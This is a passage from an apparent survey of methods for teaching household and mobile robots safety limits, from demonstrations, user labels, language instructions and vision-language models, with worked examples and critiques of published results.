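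Recent work on rewards suggests how to choose the robots. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the result that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can reveal a reward that transfers. Its method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then picks the set that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This cut the number of demonstrations needed. A similar method might work for constraints, but the paper's guarantees concern rewards.

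Another option is to give the learner a model of the robot. The full KKT conditions include terms for the dynamics, so a learner can attribute early braking to weak brakes instead of to a rule. Zhang and colleagues learn such a model and analyse how errors in it affect the inferred constraint. One likely error is in the braking limit, which calm demonstrations don't reveal.

A household with one robot could vary its speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but a rule such as "stay 20 centimetres from the edge" doesn't depend on speed. If the demonstrator always goes as close as the rule and the brakes allow, the distance at which braking starts is

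$$d(v) = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d_0$ is the margin that the rule requires. Suppose braking starts 1.2 metres from the edge at 1 metre per second, and 0.45 metres from it at half that speed. The two equations give $b = 0.5$ and $d_0 = 0.2$, so 20 centimetres belong to the rule and the rest to the brakes. Real demonstrators would leave extra room that varies from run to run, so the learner would need many more than two measurements.

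### Detours caused by the controls

The controls can also make people take a longer route. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations with a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The demonstrator had to switch modes to change axis, so the recordings showed slow movements broken into straight segments. A policy that copied them took 100 seconds to pick up an object.

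An inverse constraint learner could wrongly infer a safety rule from these segments. Suppose a demonstrator who can't move diagonally crosses a six-by-six grid between opposite corners, going along the top and down the side in 10 steps. If the learner assumes that diagonal moves were possible, the demonstrator appears to be ignoring a 5-step shortcut. If these are the only two routes compared, Scobee and Sastry's model, with a penalty of 1 per step, gives the longer one a probability of 0.7%. Five such demonstrations would make a non-existent obstacle about 75 billion times more likely than open floor.

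Telling the learner that the joystick doesn't allow diagonal moves doesn't fully explain the demonstrator's choice of route. There are 252 ten-step routes between the corners, and the demonstrator always chose one along the edges, perhaps because it has a single turn and so needs only one change of mode. To account for that, the reward would also have to include the effort of switching modes.

Li and colleagues assume the opposite, that the demonstrator took a detour because of the controls and the robot should look for a faster route. Their method ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is a number below 1. The robot then explores and earns reward for moving to states with higher values. When it travels between two states whose values the method can predict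 confidently, the method interpolates values for the states in between.

This worked very well for speed. In a grid like the one above, only this method found the diagonal. On the real arm, it cut the time from 100 seconds to 12. In a simulated maze, where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration, the trained robot exceeded the demonstrators' limit in every action and reached the goal in every run.

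The method has the opposite safety problem from the constraint learner. If a person steers around a wine glass, the method may treat the detour as an inefficiency and look for a more direct path. The experiments measured success and duration, so they don't show how often this would happen. Slow demonstrations are also ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that demonstrators may work under restricted control for safety and reliability, but a speed limit that protects the demonstrator may also protect people near the robot later.

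The interface affects the recordings even when it isn't a joystick restricted to one axis. In *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), people steered a robot with either a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that sets the robot's velocity. With the SpaceMouse they succeeded less often, took longer and needed more attempts in every task. A learner trained only on SpaceMouse recordings might infer a speed limit that nobody intended.

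Guiding the arm by hand is often better, but it may not suit every task or person. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that hand-guided demonstrations produced the best policies except in tasks involving contact forces. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), a study of eight people, notes that hand guiding requires safe access to the robot and enough physical ability, which some older adults may not have.

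The most useful extra data would be demonstrations of the same task through a second interface. If the cup stays 20 centimetres from the wine glass under both the joystick and hand guiding, the distance probably reflects a rule. If the straight segments disappear under hand guiding, the joystick caused them. Repeating the task with the same joystick but without the wine glass would be another check. Scobee and Sastry's recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle served the same purpose.

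### Mistakes in the demonstrations

The robot's limits and the controls tend to add false rules, but a demonstrator's mistakes can remove real ones. If a person accidentally breaks a rule in 5% of demonstrations, the chance of at least one violation in 40 demonstrations is 87%. A single violation would make a strict learner, which allows anything demonstrated, drop or weaken the rule.

Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, studied such errors by having 15 people with no robotics experience steer simulated robots and a real arm with a phone app. The full dataset contains 1,200 demonstrations. Some participants lost control for a while but finished the task, and others failed. One person knocked over a spoon holder but still got the spoon into the cup. A task-success check would accept that run, but a constraint learner would treat it as evidence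 that knocking over the holder is acceptable.

Their detector, called BED, assumes that correct demonstrations are in the majority and resemble each other, while mistakes vary. It trains a policy and, at the same time, gives each demonstration a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \big( c\,E_i + q\,P_i \big) + k\Big(mN - \sum_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $E_i$ is the policy's average error in predicting the actions in demonstration $i$, and $P_i$ measures how far the demonstration deviates from the typical path. The constants $c$, $q$ and $k$ set the importance of each term. An unusual demonstration adds less to the total if its weight is zero. The last term stops the method from discarding every demonstration by pulling the number it keeps towards a chosen share $m$ of the $N$ demonstrations.

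To test BED, Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of an expert's demonstrations with failed ones from the participants. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Task | Expert demonstrations only | With 20% failures | After filtering with BED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 99% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can (simulated) | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 57% | 23% | 52% |
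| Close a drawer (real) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a spoon in a cup (real) | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Clumsy demonstrations that eventually succeeded did about as much damage as failed ones. BED missed 8 of 104 clumsy demonstrations and 15 of 104 failed ones. The gains are large, but the real-robot rates are all multiples of 10%, so they may come from very few runs. The test was also easier than a home would be, where the same beginner provides both the good and the bad demonstrations. In the test, the correct demonstrations came from experts, so BED could partly rely on the difference between experts and beginners.

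Even a detector this good isn't enough for a strict constraint learner. If BED misses 14% of mistakes, the chance that at least one remains in the example with 40 demonstrations falls from 87% to about 25%.

BED also measures consistency, not safety. If people in a household always reach across a lit burner, BED will keep those demonstrations. It may discard the only demonstration that shows how to treat a spill, such as a single detour around a puddle. Ordinary variety is less of a problem. A later test used 20 demonstrations of grasping a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right and 20 with errors. BED identified all the errors and accepted both handles.

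That test comes from *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026), which discards only the faulty part of a demonstration. GiB first uses BED to find good demonstrations and divides every demonstration into steps, such as picking up an object and placing it in a drawer. It then measures how far each step deviates from the good examples of that step and removes the ones that deviate most. Someone has to choose how many to remove, and removing too many hurts performance.

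In one test, a real robot arm had to put a piece of toy or real food in a drawer and close it. It succeeded 15% of the time when trained on all 60 demonstrations, 45% with BED and 70% with GiB. The average gain in simulation was smaller, from 65% to 71% with BED and 73% with GiB. The researchers staged the mistakes on the real arm because letting beginners make real ones was too risky.

It is hard to explain why training on only the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15% success on the real arm, since BED is supposed to keep roughly those same 40. Chance may account for some of the gap from BED's result, because that test had only 20 runs.

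More demonstrations of the same task would help identify mistakes, because an accident seldom happens the same way twice. People could also mark their own mistakes, but *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that grading demonstrations takes time and effort. The recordings may reveal some mistakes without this extra work. Sojib and colleagues noticed that the deviation rises when a demonstrator goes wrong and falls again as they recover, and they suggest training robots on these recoveries. A constraint learner could use them too. Someone who lets a cup drift towards the table's edge and then pulls it back has shown that the edge matters, even though the cup never fell.

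## Safety limits given by users through labels and language

A user who knows the safety rules can give them to the robot directly, instead of leaving it to infer them from detours and near-misses. The user can mark positions that feel dangerous, point out recordings in which something went wrong, or state a limit in words. Under this approach, a policy is safe if it stays within the user's limits, so what counts as safe can differ between two kitchens or between two people in the same kitchen.

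### Marking positions that feel too close

Most people can show how close is too close for a hot cup. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a system that relies on this ability. It treats every state in the user's task demonstrations as safe and prompts the user for examples of dangerous states.

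SECURE uses near-dangerous states as examples so that nobody has to get hurt to provide one. The robot would have to pass through these states before it could do harm. For a robot holding coffee, the user moves an arm around the stationary robot and marks the positions that feel too close. If the near-dangerous states completely surround the dangerous ones, avoiding them keeps the robot from reaching the real danger.

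A neural network $h$ learns to separate the two sets by minimising

$$\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{safe}} \max(-h(s),0) \;+\; \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{near-dangerous}} \max(h(s),0).$$

The first sum penalises negative values at safe states, and the second penalises positive values at near-dangerous states. With the sums as printed, a network that outputs zero everywhere would also get a perfect score, though requiring a small margin on each side of zero would rule this out.

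The robot then applies the barrier rule from the table-edge example. At each step, SECURE samples a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads, and discards those that would make $h$ fall too fast. It averages the remaining actions, so the robot still moves roughly in the direction given by the policy. If too few actions pass, it samples more widely. The prediction requires a model of the robot's motion, which Yang and colleagues supplied.

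The researchers tested SECURE on a real robot arm cutting tofu, after recording 450 near-dangerous states with their own arms near the knife. Two ordinary imitation methods brought the knife into contact with a person's arm in all ten runs. SECURE avoided contact in all ten and finished the task in nine. This is a large improvement, but ten runs without contact are compatible with a true contact rate of up to 26%.

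### A study with coffee

Yang and colleagues also asked twelve people without robotics training to teach an arm to serve coffee. Each person guided the arm through the task five times. The researchers replayed the movement, paused it at four points, and asked the person to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. This took 45 to 60 minutes per person and produced about 5,000 labelled states.

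In a second session, the participants reached for books while the robot put down a cup. The researchers compared policies and barrier functions trained on one person's data with ones trained on everybody's. The table shows the average ratings.

| Policy trained on | Barrier function trained on | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own demonstrations | Own labels | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
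| Own demonstrations | Everyone's labels | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's demonstrations | Own labels | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's demonstrations | Everyone's labels | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A shared policy with a personal barrier function received the highest ratings, and a policy from one person's demonstrations with a personal barrier function received the lowest, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that robots may learn skills best from many people and safety limits from the individual. Some comments about the shared barrier function support this. One participant said the robot seemed to be aiming the cup at their face, and another called the function overly safe. Every condition used SECURE, so the study can't show whether people would have felt less safe without it.

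It is also unclear how much the labels contributed to SECURE's results in simulation. Yang and colleagues describe the system as robust even when half the labels are wrong. In a simulated task where an arm had to push a tall block without toppling it, flipping 10% of the labels cut the success rate from 99% to 78% and raised the share of runs in which the block fell from 0% to 17%. With half the labels flipped, the success rate was 65%, but the block fell in only 3% of runs. If the flips were random, those labels contained almost no information about danger, so something else must have kept the block upright. Perhaps the filter changed the robot's movements in a way that happened to be safe.

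Having too few dangerous examples caused a clearer problem. In a simulated driving task with four safe states for every dangerous one, the network classified every state as safe, and the car crashed in 74% of runs instead of 3%. A block-pushing task still worked at the same ratio. Household recordings would probably be even more unbalanced.

### Labelling failures in camera images

SECURE's users have to judge how much warning the robot needs. A person can more easily look at a picture and say whether something has already spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such labels to build what they call a latent safety filter. It has three learned parts:

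1. A world model compresses camera images into an internal state $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative if the failure has already happened and positive otherwise.
3. A value function $V(z)$ finds the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

Leaving out randomness, the value function satisfies

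$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$. Suppose the robot has just jerked an open bag of candy upwards by its closed end. Nothing is on the table yet, so $\ell(z)$ is 0.7. If every available action leads to a spill with a value of −1, then $V(z)$ is −1 too, and the bag is already in the backward reachable tube. If lowering the bag gently would lead to a value of 0.5, $V(z)$ is 0.5 and the robot can still recover. The filter checks the value after the policy's proposed action and switches to the safest action it knows if that value is too low.

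The user only has to label the failure set, and the world model determines how early the robot must react. The labels can also describe rules that a collision check can't. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%.

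For the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spilling candy. They labelled the failures by hand. They also trained a deliberately poor policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that no candy could spill. Once the bag was open, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A better policy spilled a single Skittle in one of 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't seem to interfere with it.

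The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar but that the world model had no basis for predicting how the new ones would move.

### Information that the latent state leaves out

A world model learns to predict, and it can do this well while discarding details that matter for safety. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the cost. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then count the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. They call this share the overlap.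 An invented example with 100 safe actions shows how it works:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bag still, slow lift | 60 | 0 |
| Bag swinging, slow lift | 30 | 2 |
| Bag swinging, fast lift | 10 | 18 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action must refuse every action in the last two cells. This includes 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. Real filters can make distinctions within a cell, but they can't separate two situations with exactly the same latent state and action.

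Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trains a classifier on top of an already trained world model, as in the Skittles test. The second adds the labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But no encoder can recover information missing from the camera images, such as whether a jar holds water or solvent.

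### Changing the limit without retraining

Nakamura and colleagues' filter enforces one constraint, and each new constraint requires a new value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user change the constraint by supplying a picture of the unwanted outcome. The failure set becomes every state that resembles the picture closely enough:

$$\mathcal{F}(z_c) = \{\, z : \text{sim}(z, z_c) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

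Here $z_c$ is the latent state for the picture and $\tau$ is a threshold that sets the size of the forbidden region. Training uses randomly chosen images from the robot's recordings as possible failures, so a single filter learns to avoid many outcomes.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table while keeping them out of a region shown in a picture. In 30 recorded sweeps aimed at such regions, the filter kept the chocolates outside the forbidden distance more than 98% of the time. It also handled a region between two others, which three separately trained filters all missed.

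The user's picture doesn't fully define the constraint, however, because a photograph of chocolates in a corner also shows the brush, the lighting and the table. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 labelled recordings to train an extra network that compares only the positions of the objects. In a simulated driving task, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without a similar network and 8% with one. The designers therefore decide in advance what kind of constraint a user can set with a picture. The method also works only with images like those in its training data.

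Words can identify the relevant object more directly than a picture. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* presents one filter that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" along with the camera images. The results so far are modest and come only from simulation. When the robot had to move a block past named objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The collision rate was also 46% when the filter received the exact positions of all the objects, so perception can't be the only problem.

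The filter responded to what the instruction named. In separate runs that steered the robot towards one object, the robot touched the object 26% of the time when it was forbidden and 74% of the time when it was permitted. With objects that were new to the filter, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made little difference.

### Instructions for a mobile robot

A filter is easier to check if it turns the instruction into an explicit rule first. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, do this for robots that drive around buildings and gardens. Their system has three stages:

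1. A language model, GPT-4o, fills in a template with the type of constraint, the object it concerns, the distance to keep, and the maximum speeds for driving and turning.
2. Two image models locate the object. One can find objects from a description but outlines them roughly, and the other draws accurate outlines without knowing which object the user meant. The system combines their results with depth measurements and marks the object on a map.
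3. A safety filter simulates many possible sequences of commands and finds the smallest safety margin along each. If the planned command would leave too little margin, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

The margin depends on the instruction. For "be extra careful near stairs", a simplified version is

$$l = \max(d - d_{\min},\; v_{\max} - v),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the stairs and $v$ is the robot's speed. The robot is safe if $l$ is positive, which requires it to be either far enough away or slow enough. With a distance of 1 metre and a limit of 0.3 metres per second, it may drive at 0.8 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the stairs, but not when it is half a metre away.

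Feng and colleagues ran each instruction five times in simulation and compared their filter with one that only prevented collisions. The table shows how often the robot obeyed the instruction throughout a run.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Language filter | Collision filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% |
| Don't pass beneath | Avoid going beneath ladders | 100% | 80% |
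| Keep a distance | Maintain 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 0% |
| Slow down | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 17% |
| Several rules at once | Avoid the table, move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% |
| Indirect warnings | Fruits can fall from the trees | 100% | 0% |

The robot nearly always obeyed the user's limits but didn't always reach its goal. With indirect warnings, it reached the goal safely in only 60% of runs. In the rest, it ran out of time because it had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planner.

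The language model filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is a good response to an unclear safety rule because a wrong guess might go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. In a real office, a small wheeled robot obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk", but took the shortcut underneath when it had only a collision filter.

The simulations used perfect sensors, but real sensors will sometimes miss objects. If the image models don't find a crib, it won't be on the map and the robot won't slow down for it. The template also limits what users can ask for. "Be quiet around the bed" can only become a distance or a speed limit, so a robot with a loud motor could obey the resulting rule and still wake the patient. Feng and colleagues leave manipulation, which involves fragile objects and force limits, to future work.

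### Whose tolerance should count

People differ in how close or how fast they want a robot to move. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that robots should learn these differences. They compare robots to cars, where some passengers dislike fast driving and others find slow driving frustrating. People may not use a robot that seems reckless or timid, even if it never hurts anyone.

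They propose that users label recorded behaviour as safe, risky or unsafe, and that the robot learn a personal filter from the labels. As users gain trust, they could change the labels on old recordings instead of making new ones. The robot could save them time by asking only about behaviour near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The proposal has not been tested in experiments, but the coffee study gives it weak support.

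*Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021) describes an earlier method in which users only rate each whole demonstration, including failed ones, instead of labeling individual moments. The method first gives every point in a failed run a negative value, then relaxes this for points that also appear in successful runs. If a wheelchair passes through a doorway in both a successful and a failed run but hits a table only in the failed one, the method attributes the failure to the part near the table. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, the method located an obstacle that the learner had no information about. It also rated a harmless area as less safe because few successful runs had passed through it.

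The main objection to personal limits is that a user can't decide what risk is acceptable for other people. An owner who is happy for the robot to swing a pan past their shoulder may have a visitor with poor balance or a toddler who runs into the kitchen. Standards bodies, by contrast, judge acceptable risk by what society tolerates.

Prabhakar and Billard's design partly answers this, because they want personal filters on top of baseline safety requirements. If both take the form of barrier functions, the robot could use

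$$h(s) = \min\big(h_{\text{baseline}}(s),\; h_{\text{user}}(s)\big).$$

A robot could let users tighten a baseline safety limit but not loosen it. If the baseline keeps a knife 30 centimetres from any person, a user who asks for 60 centimetres gets 60, and a user who asks for 10 still gets 30. This protects bystanders only if the baseline suits them, and 30 centimetres may be too little for a toddler. The robot could also apply the strictest limit of anyone in the room, but it would have to recognise who is there and use a cautious default for strangers.

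Users can also misjudge the risk to themselves. In the invented example of the older adult's home, the risk of serious injury was 6 in 10,000 per carry. At five carries a day, there is an 89% chance that nobody gets seriously hurt in the first 40 days. The owner might then relax the limits, even though each carry is as risky as it was on the first day. It seems reasonable to let users change limits that concern comfort, such as how fast the arm moves at a distance, as they get used to the robot. Limits that prevent rare, serious injuries should probably stay fixed unless there is stronger evidence of safety than a month without an injury.

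### Where labelled failures come from

Someone has to produce the failures that these filters learn from. Spilling Skittles 150 times is tedious but harmless, whereas doing the same with hot oil would be too dangerous. Practising with water instead might not be enough, because a filter trained on Skittles bags failed on bags of M&M's. SECURE avoids real harm by using near-dangerous positions, but this works best when the danger is easy to act out, such as by holding an arm near a knife. There is no obvious near-dangerous position for food that will make someone ill the next day.

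Statistical guarantees require still more examples of failure. Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, a standard method, to set a filter's threshold so that the filter accepts a dangerous action with probability at most $\delta$. This requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ dangerous examples not used in training, so a limit of 1% requires 99 examples and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the dangers the robot will meet, which is hard to ensure before the robot has entered the house.

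Manufacturers could record robot failures in a laboratory and let owners choose among the resulting constraints with a picture or a sentence. This seems more realistic than asking each household to stage accidents, although the constraints would cover only the kinds of failure the manufacturer thought of.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could take over the labelling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven such models on simulated images in which a robot had or hadn't disturbed a forbidden object. The model with the best overall accuracy, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn to accept many failures, which is more dangerous than rejecting harmless outcomes.

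### What users don't think to mention

Labels and instructions cover only the dangers that someone thought of. Suppose 50 rules matter in a household and the owner has a 90% chance of remembering each one, independently of the others. On average they leave out five, and the chance that they name all 50 is about 0.5%. The missing rules may well be the most obvious ones, because people rarely tell another adult not to put a blanket on a space heater.

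The robot can ask questions to clarify limits that the user has already raised, such as whether 40 centimetres from the face is still too close. But if it only asks about uncertain cases near a known boundary, it will never ask about the heater. A checklist from the manufacturer would catch common hazards, though few owners would answer hundreds of questions before using the robot. The robot would have to recognise the remaining hazards without being told, or the owner would have to add rules after something had gone wrong.

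## Inferring safety rules from the scene with vision-language models

One approach defines a policy as safe if it obeys the rules that a general-purpose vision-language model infers from the scene. The robot can send the model a picture of the room and ask what could go wrong. These models learn from huge collections of text and images, which include plenty of fire-safety advice. They can therefore supply rules that owners seldom mention and demonstrations rarely show, such as keeping blankets off space heaters. Most of these rules concern semantic safety, the common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full.

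In the earlier notation, the model estimates the context $z$ in $c(s,a,z) \le 0$, so a cautious robot has fewer contexts to allow for. A model that recognises a walking frame beside the sofa can infer that someone in the home may have poor balance, so a spill would be serious. But it can't tell water from solvent in an unlabelled jar.

### From a camera image to a map of safe cells

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* presents CORE, a system for mobile robots in buildings they have never seen before. CORE starts with only a general guideline, such as "follow pedestrian social norms", and works in four steps:

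1. A vision-language model lists the objects and surfaces in the camera image that matter for safety, and attaches a spatial relation to each. ON marks a surface as suitable for driving, and NEAR marks a solid object to avoid. AROUND marks the area surrounding a hazard, such as a wet floor sign, and BETWEEN marks the area enclosed by several objects, such as a line of traffic cones. The model also writes down its reasons.
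2. An image model outlines each listed item. CORE widens the outline for AROUND and fills in the gaps for BETWEEN. The safe part of the image is everything marked safe minus everything marked unsafe.
3. A depth camera turns the pixels into points in space, and CORE sorts these into a floor map with 20-centimetre cells. It estimates the probability that a cell is safe as $n_{\text{safe}}/(n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}})$, where each $n$ counts points, and accepts the cell if the result is at least 0.5.
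4. CORE sets $h(x)$ to the robot's distance from the edge of the safe region, with a minus sign if the robot is outside it. A safety filter then applies the barrier rule from the table-edge example. With CORE's setting of $\alpha = 0.25$ per second and a top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot starts to slow down 1.4 metres from the edge.

The third step can delay the robot's response to a hazard. Suppose a cell beside a wet floor sign has collected 60 safe points from three images before the model detects the sign. The next image adds 20 unsafe points, but this only lowers the estimate to 60/80, or 0.75, so the cell still counts as safe. The robot won't avoid the cell until the unsafe points outnumber the earlier safe ones.

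The size of the buffer is also somewhat arbitrary, because CORE widens outlines by a fixed number of pixels, which cover more floor when the object is further away. With the simulated camera, a sign seen from 7 metres away gets a buffer of roughly 64 centimetres on each side, but only 27 centimetres when seen from 3 metres away.

### Tests on mobile robots

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, they steered the robot towards unsafe places, such as an area closed off by cones or a spot within a metre of a working forklift. In six others, the planned route was safe and the filter only had to let the robot through. They ran each task five times, for a total of 60 trials.

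| Method | Unsafe tasks handled correctly | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Rules fixed beforehand | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance alone | 0% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the robot needs to see the scene before choosing its rules. For the third row, a language model wrote rules from the same instructions without an image, and most were too generic to help. An owner who knows the building could write much better ones, so the comparison doesn't show that CORE beats rules stated by users. The 93.3% also comes from only 30 trials, 28 of them successful, so the true failure rate could be almost 20%.

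On a real four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE handled 86.6% of both safe and unsafe tasks correctly. Most failures came from misidentifying objects or putting the rule in the wrong place on the map. A more worrying failure occurred in the simulated hospital, where the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a clearly visible wet floor sign. It included the sign in the other four runs of that task.

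These were all navigation tests in which a simple controller, rather than a policy learned by imitation, drove the robot towards set points. CORE's filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it could probably correct a learned driving policy too. Manipulation would require a different representation, because a floor map can't show that a cup is tilting or that a grip is too tight.

### What the 90% guarantee assumes

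CORE has a probabilistic guarantee that the robot will enter an unsafe area on at most 10% of its trips. The guarantee relies on the robot having several chances to detect a hazard as it approaches. The calculation assumes the hazard is 4 metres away, the robot drives at 0.35 metres per second, and the model takes about 3 seconds per image, so the model can process three images before the robot reaches the hazard. If the model had an independent 75% chance of detecting the hazard in each image, the chance of missing it in all three would be $0.25^3$, or 1.6%. The actual proof is more conservative because it also accounts for how close the robot gets before it detects the hazard.

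The assumptions are optimistic. The model averaged 4.1 seconds per image in one test and 4.4 in another, which leaves enough time to process only two images. At the same detection rate, the chance of missing the hazard in both is about 6%.

The looks also aren't independent, since a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is probably hard to recognise in the next. The main text says a third of the permitted risk is set aside for scenes where the model keeps failing, but the calculation in the appendix doesn't include this allowance. According to the appendix, if the model always fails in a quarter of scenes and works almost perfectly in the rest, the guarantee falls to 75%.

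The detection rate comes from 100 images of the researchers' own test environments. The model correctly identified the unsafe regions in 85% of cases, and the researchers lowered this to 75% to allow for statistical error. That adjustment doesn't account for differences between those environments and a real kitchen.

Even if all the assumptions held, a 90% guarantee would be weak for a home. A robot that makes five trips a day could enter an unsafe area every other day.

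### Combining common sense with videos of people

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, use both general knowledge and demonstrations. A vision-language model may know that water is dangerous near a laptop, but a video shows how much distance a careful person keeps. Their method combines the two into a score called viability, which is high when a situation is safe:

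$$v(d,\phi) = P(\hat d < d \mid \text{safe}, \phi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi).$$

Here $\phi$ is a pair of objects, such as a cup and a laptop, and $d$ is the distance between them. The first factor is the share of distances $\hat d$ in safe videos that were shorter than $d$. The second is the prior, the model's estimate that the two objects are safe together at any distance. Risk is the opposite of viability, for example $1 - v$.

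The formula comes from Bayes' rule but omits the denominator $P(\hat d < d \mid \phi)$, which would require recordings of unsafe behaviour to calculate. Chen and colleagues argue that they can drop it if, apart from safety and the task, every pair of objects is equally likely to be at any given distance. This assumption is doubtful for recordings of everyday life. A toothbrush and a toaster are usually far apart because nobody uses them together, so the method could classify the pair as dangerous. The researchers reduce this problem by recording only people moving one object past another.

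A prior of zero would make the viability zero at every distance, so the method first adjusts the prior $P$ to $1 - e^{-0.5d}(1-P)$, with $d$ in metres. In these invented examples, the prior is 0.2 for the laptop and 0.9 for the cereal box:

| Cup's position | Safe video distances shorter than this | Adjusted prior | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm from a laptop | 10% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 40 cm from a laptop | 50% | 0.35 | 0.17 |
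| 20 cm from a cereal box | 60% | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In their robot tests, Chen and colleagues required a viability of at least 0.1. The robot could then carry the cup 20 centimetres from the cereal box but would have to stay further from the laptop.

The method needs very few demonstrations. One person recorded seven videos of 30 seconds to two minutes, moving objects safely around other objects on a table. The software measured distances only to objects on the straight line between the start and the goal, where the person had a reason to detour. For the prior, ChatGPT 5 rated about 60,000 pairs drawn from 338 kinds of household objects on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). Unlike the latent safety filters of Nakamura and colleagues, the method doesn't need examples of spills.

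Chen and colleagues tested the scores by having 17 people watch videos of a cup moving along different routes in two scenes and rank the routes by risk. In both scenes, their method picked the same safest and riskiest routes as the people did. Answers from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 often differed from the people's rankings and changed when the question was repeated. But the comparison favoured Chen and colleagues' method, because it used 20 frames while the other models were given only the first and last frames of each video.

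The researchers also used the scores to plan routes for a real robot arm, and asked 14 people to rate the results of 16 experiments. The table shows how many of the 224 ratings were in the best category and how many were in the best two.

| Source of the route | Best rating | Best two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the risk field | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the robot | 62 | 191 |
| Diffusion Policy | 14 | 29 |
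| Vision-language-action model | 13 | 31 |

The planner's routes seemed about as careful as a person's, which is impressive for seven videos. The two learned policies did badly, but they had only about 30 demonstrations, roughly one for each pair of objects. The risk field steered a conventional planner but was not used to correct either learned policy. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to choose among several motions proposed by a policy, which would test it more directly for imitation learning.

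### Risk that depends on what is in the way

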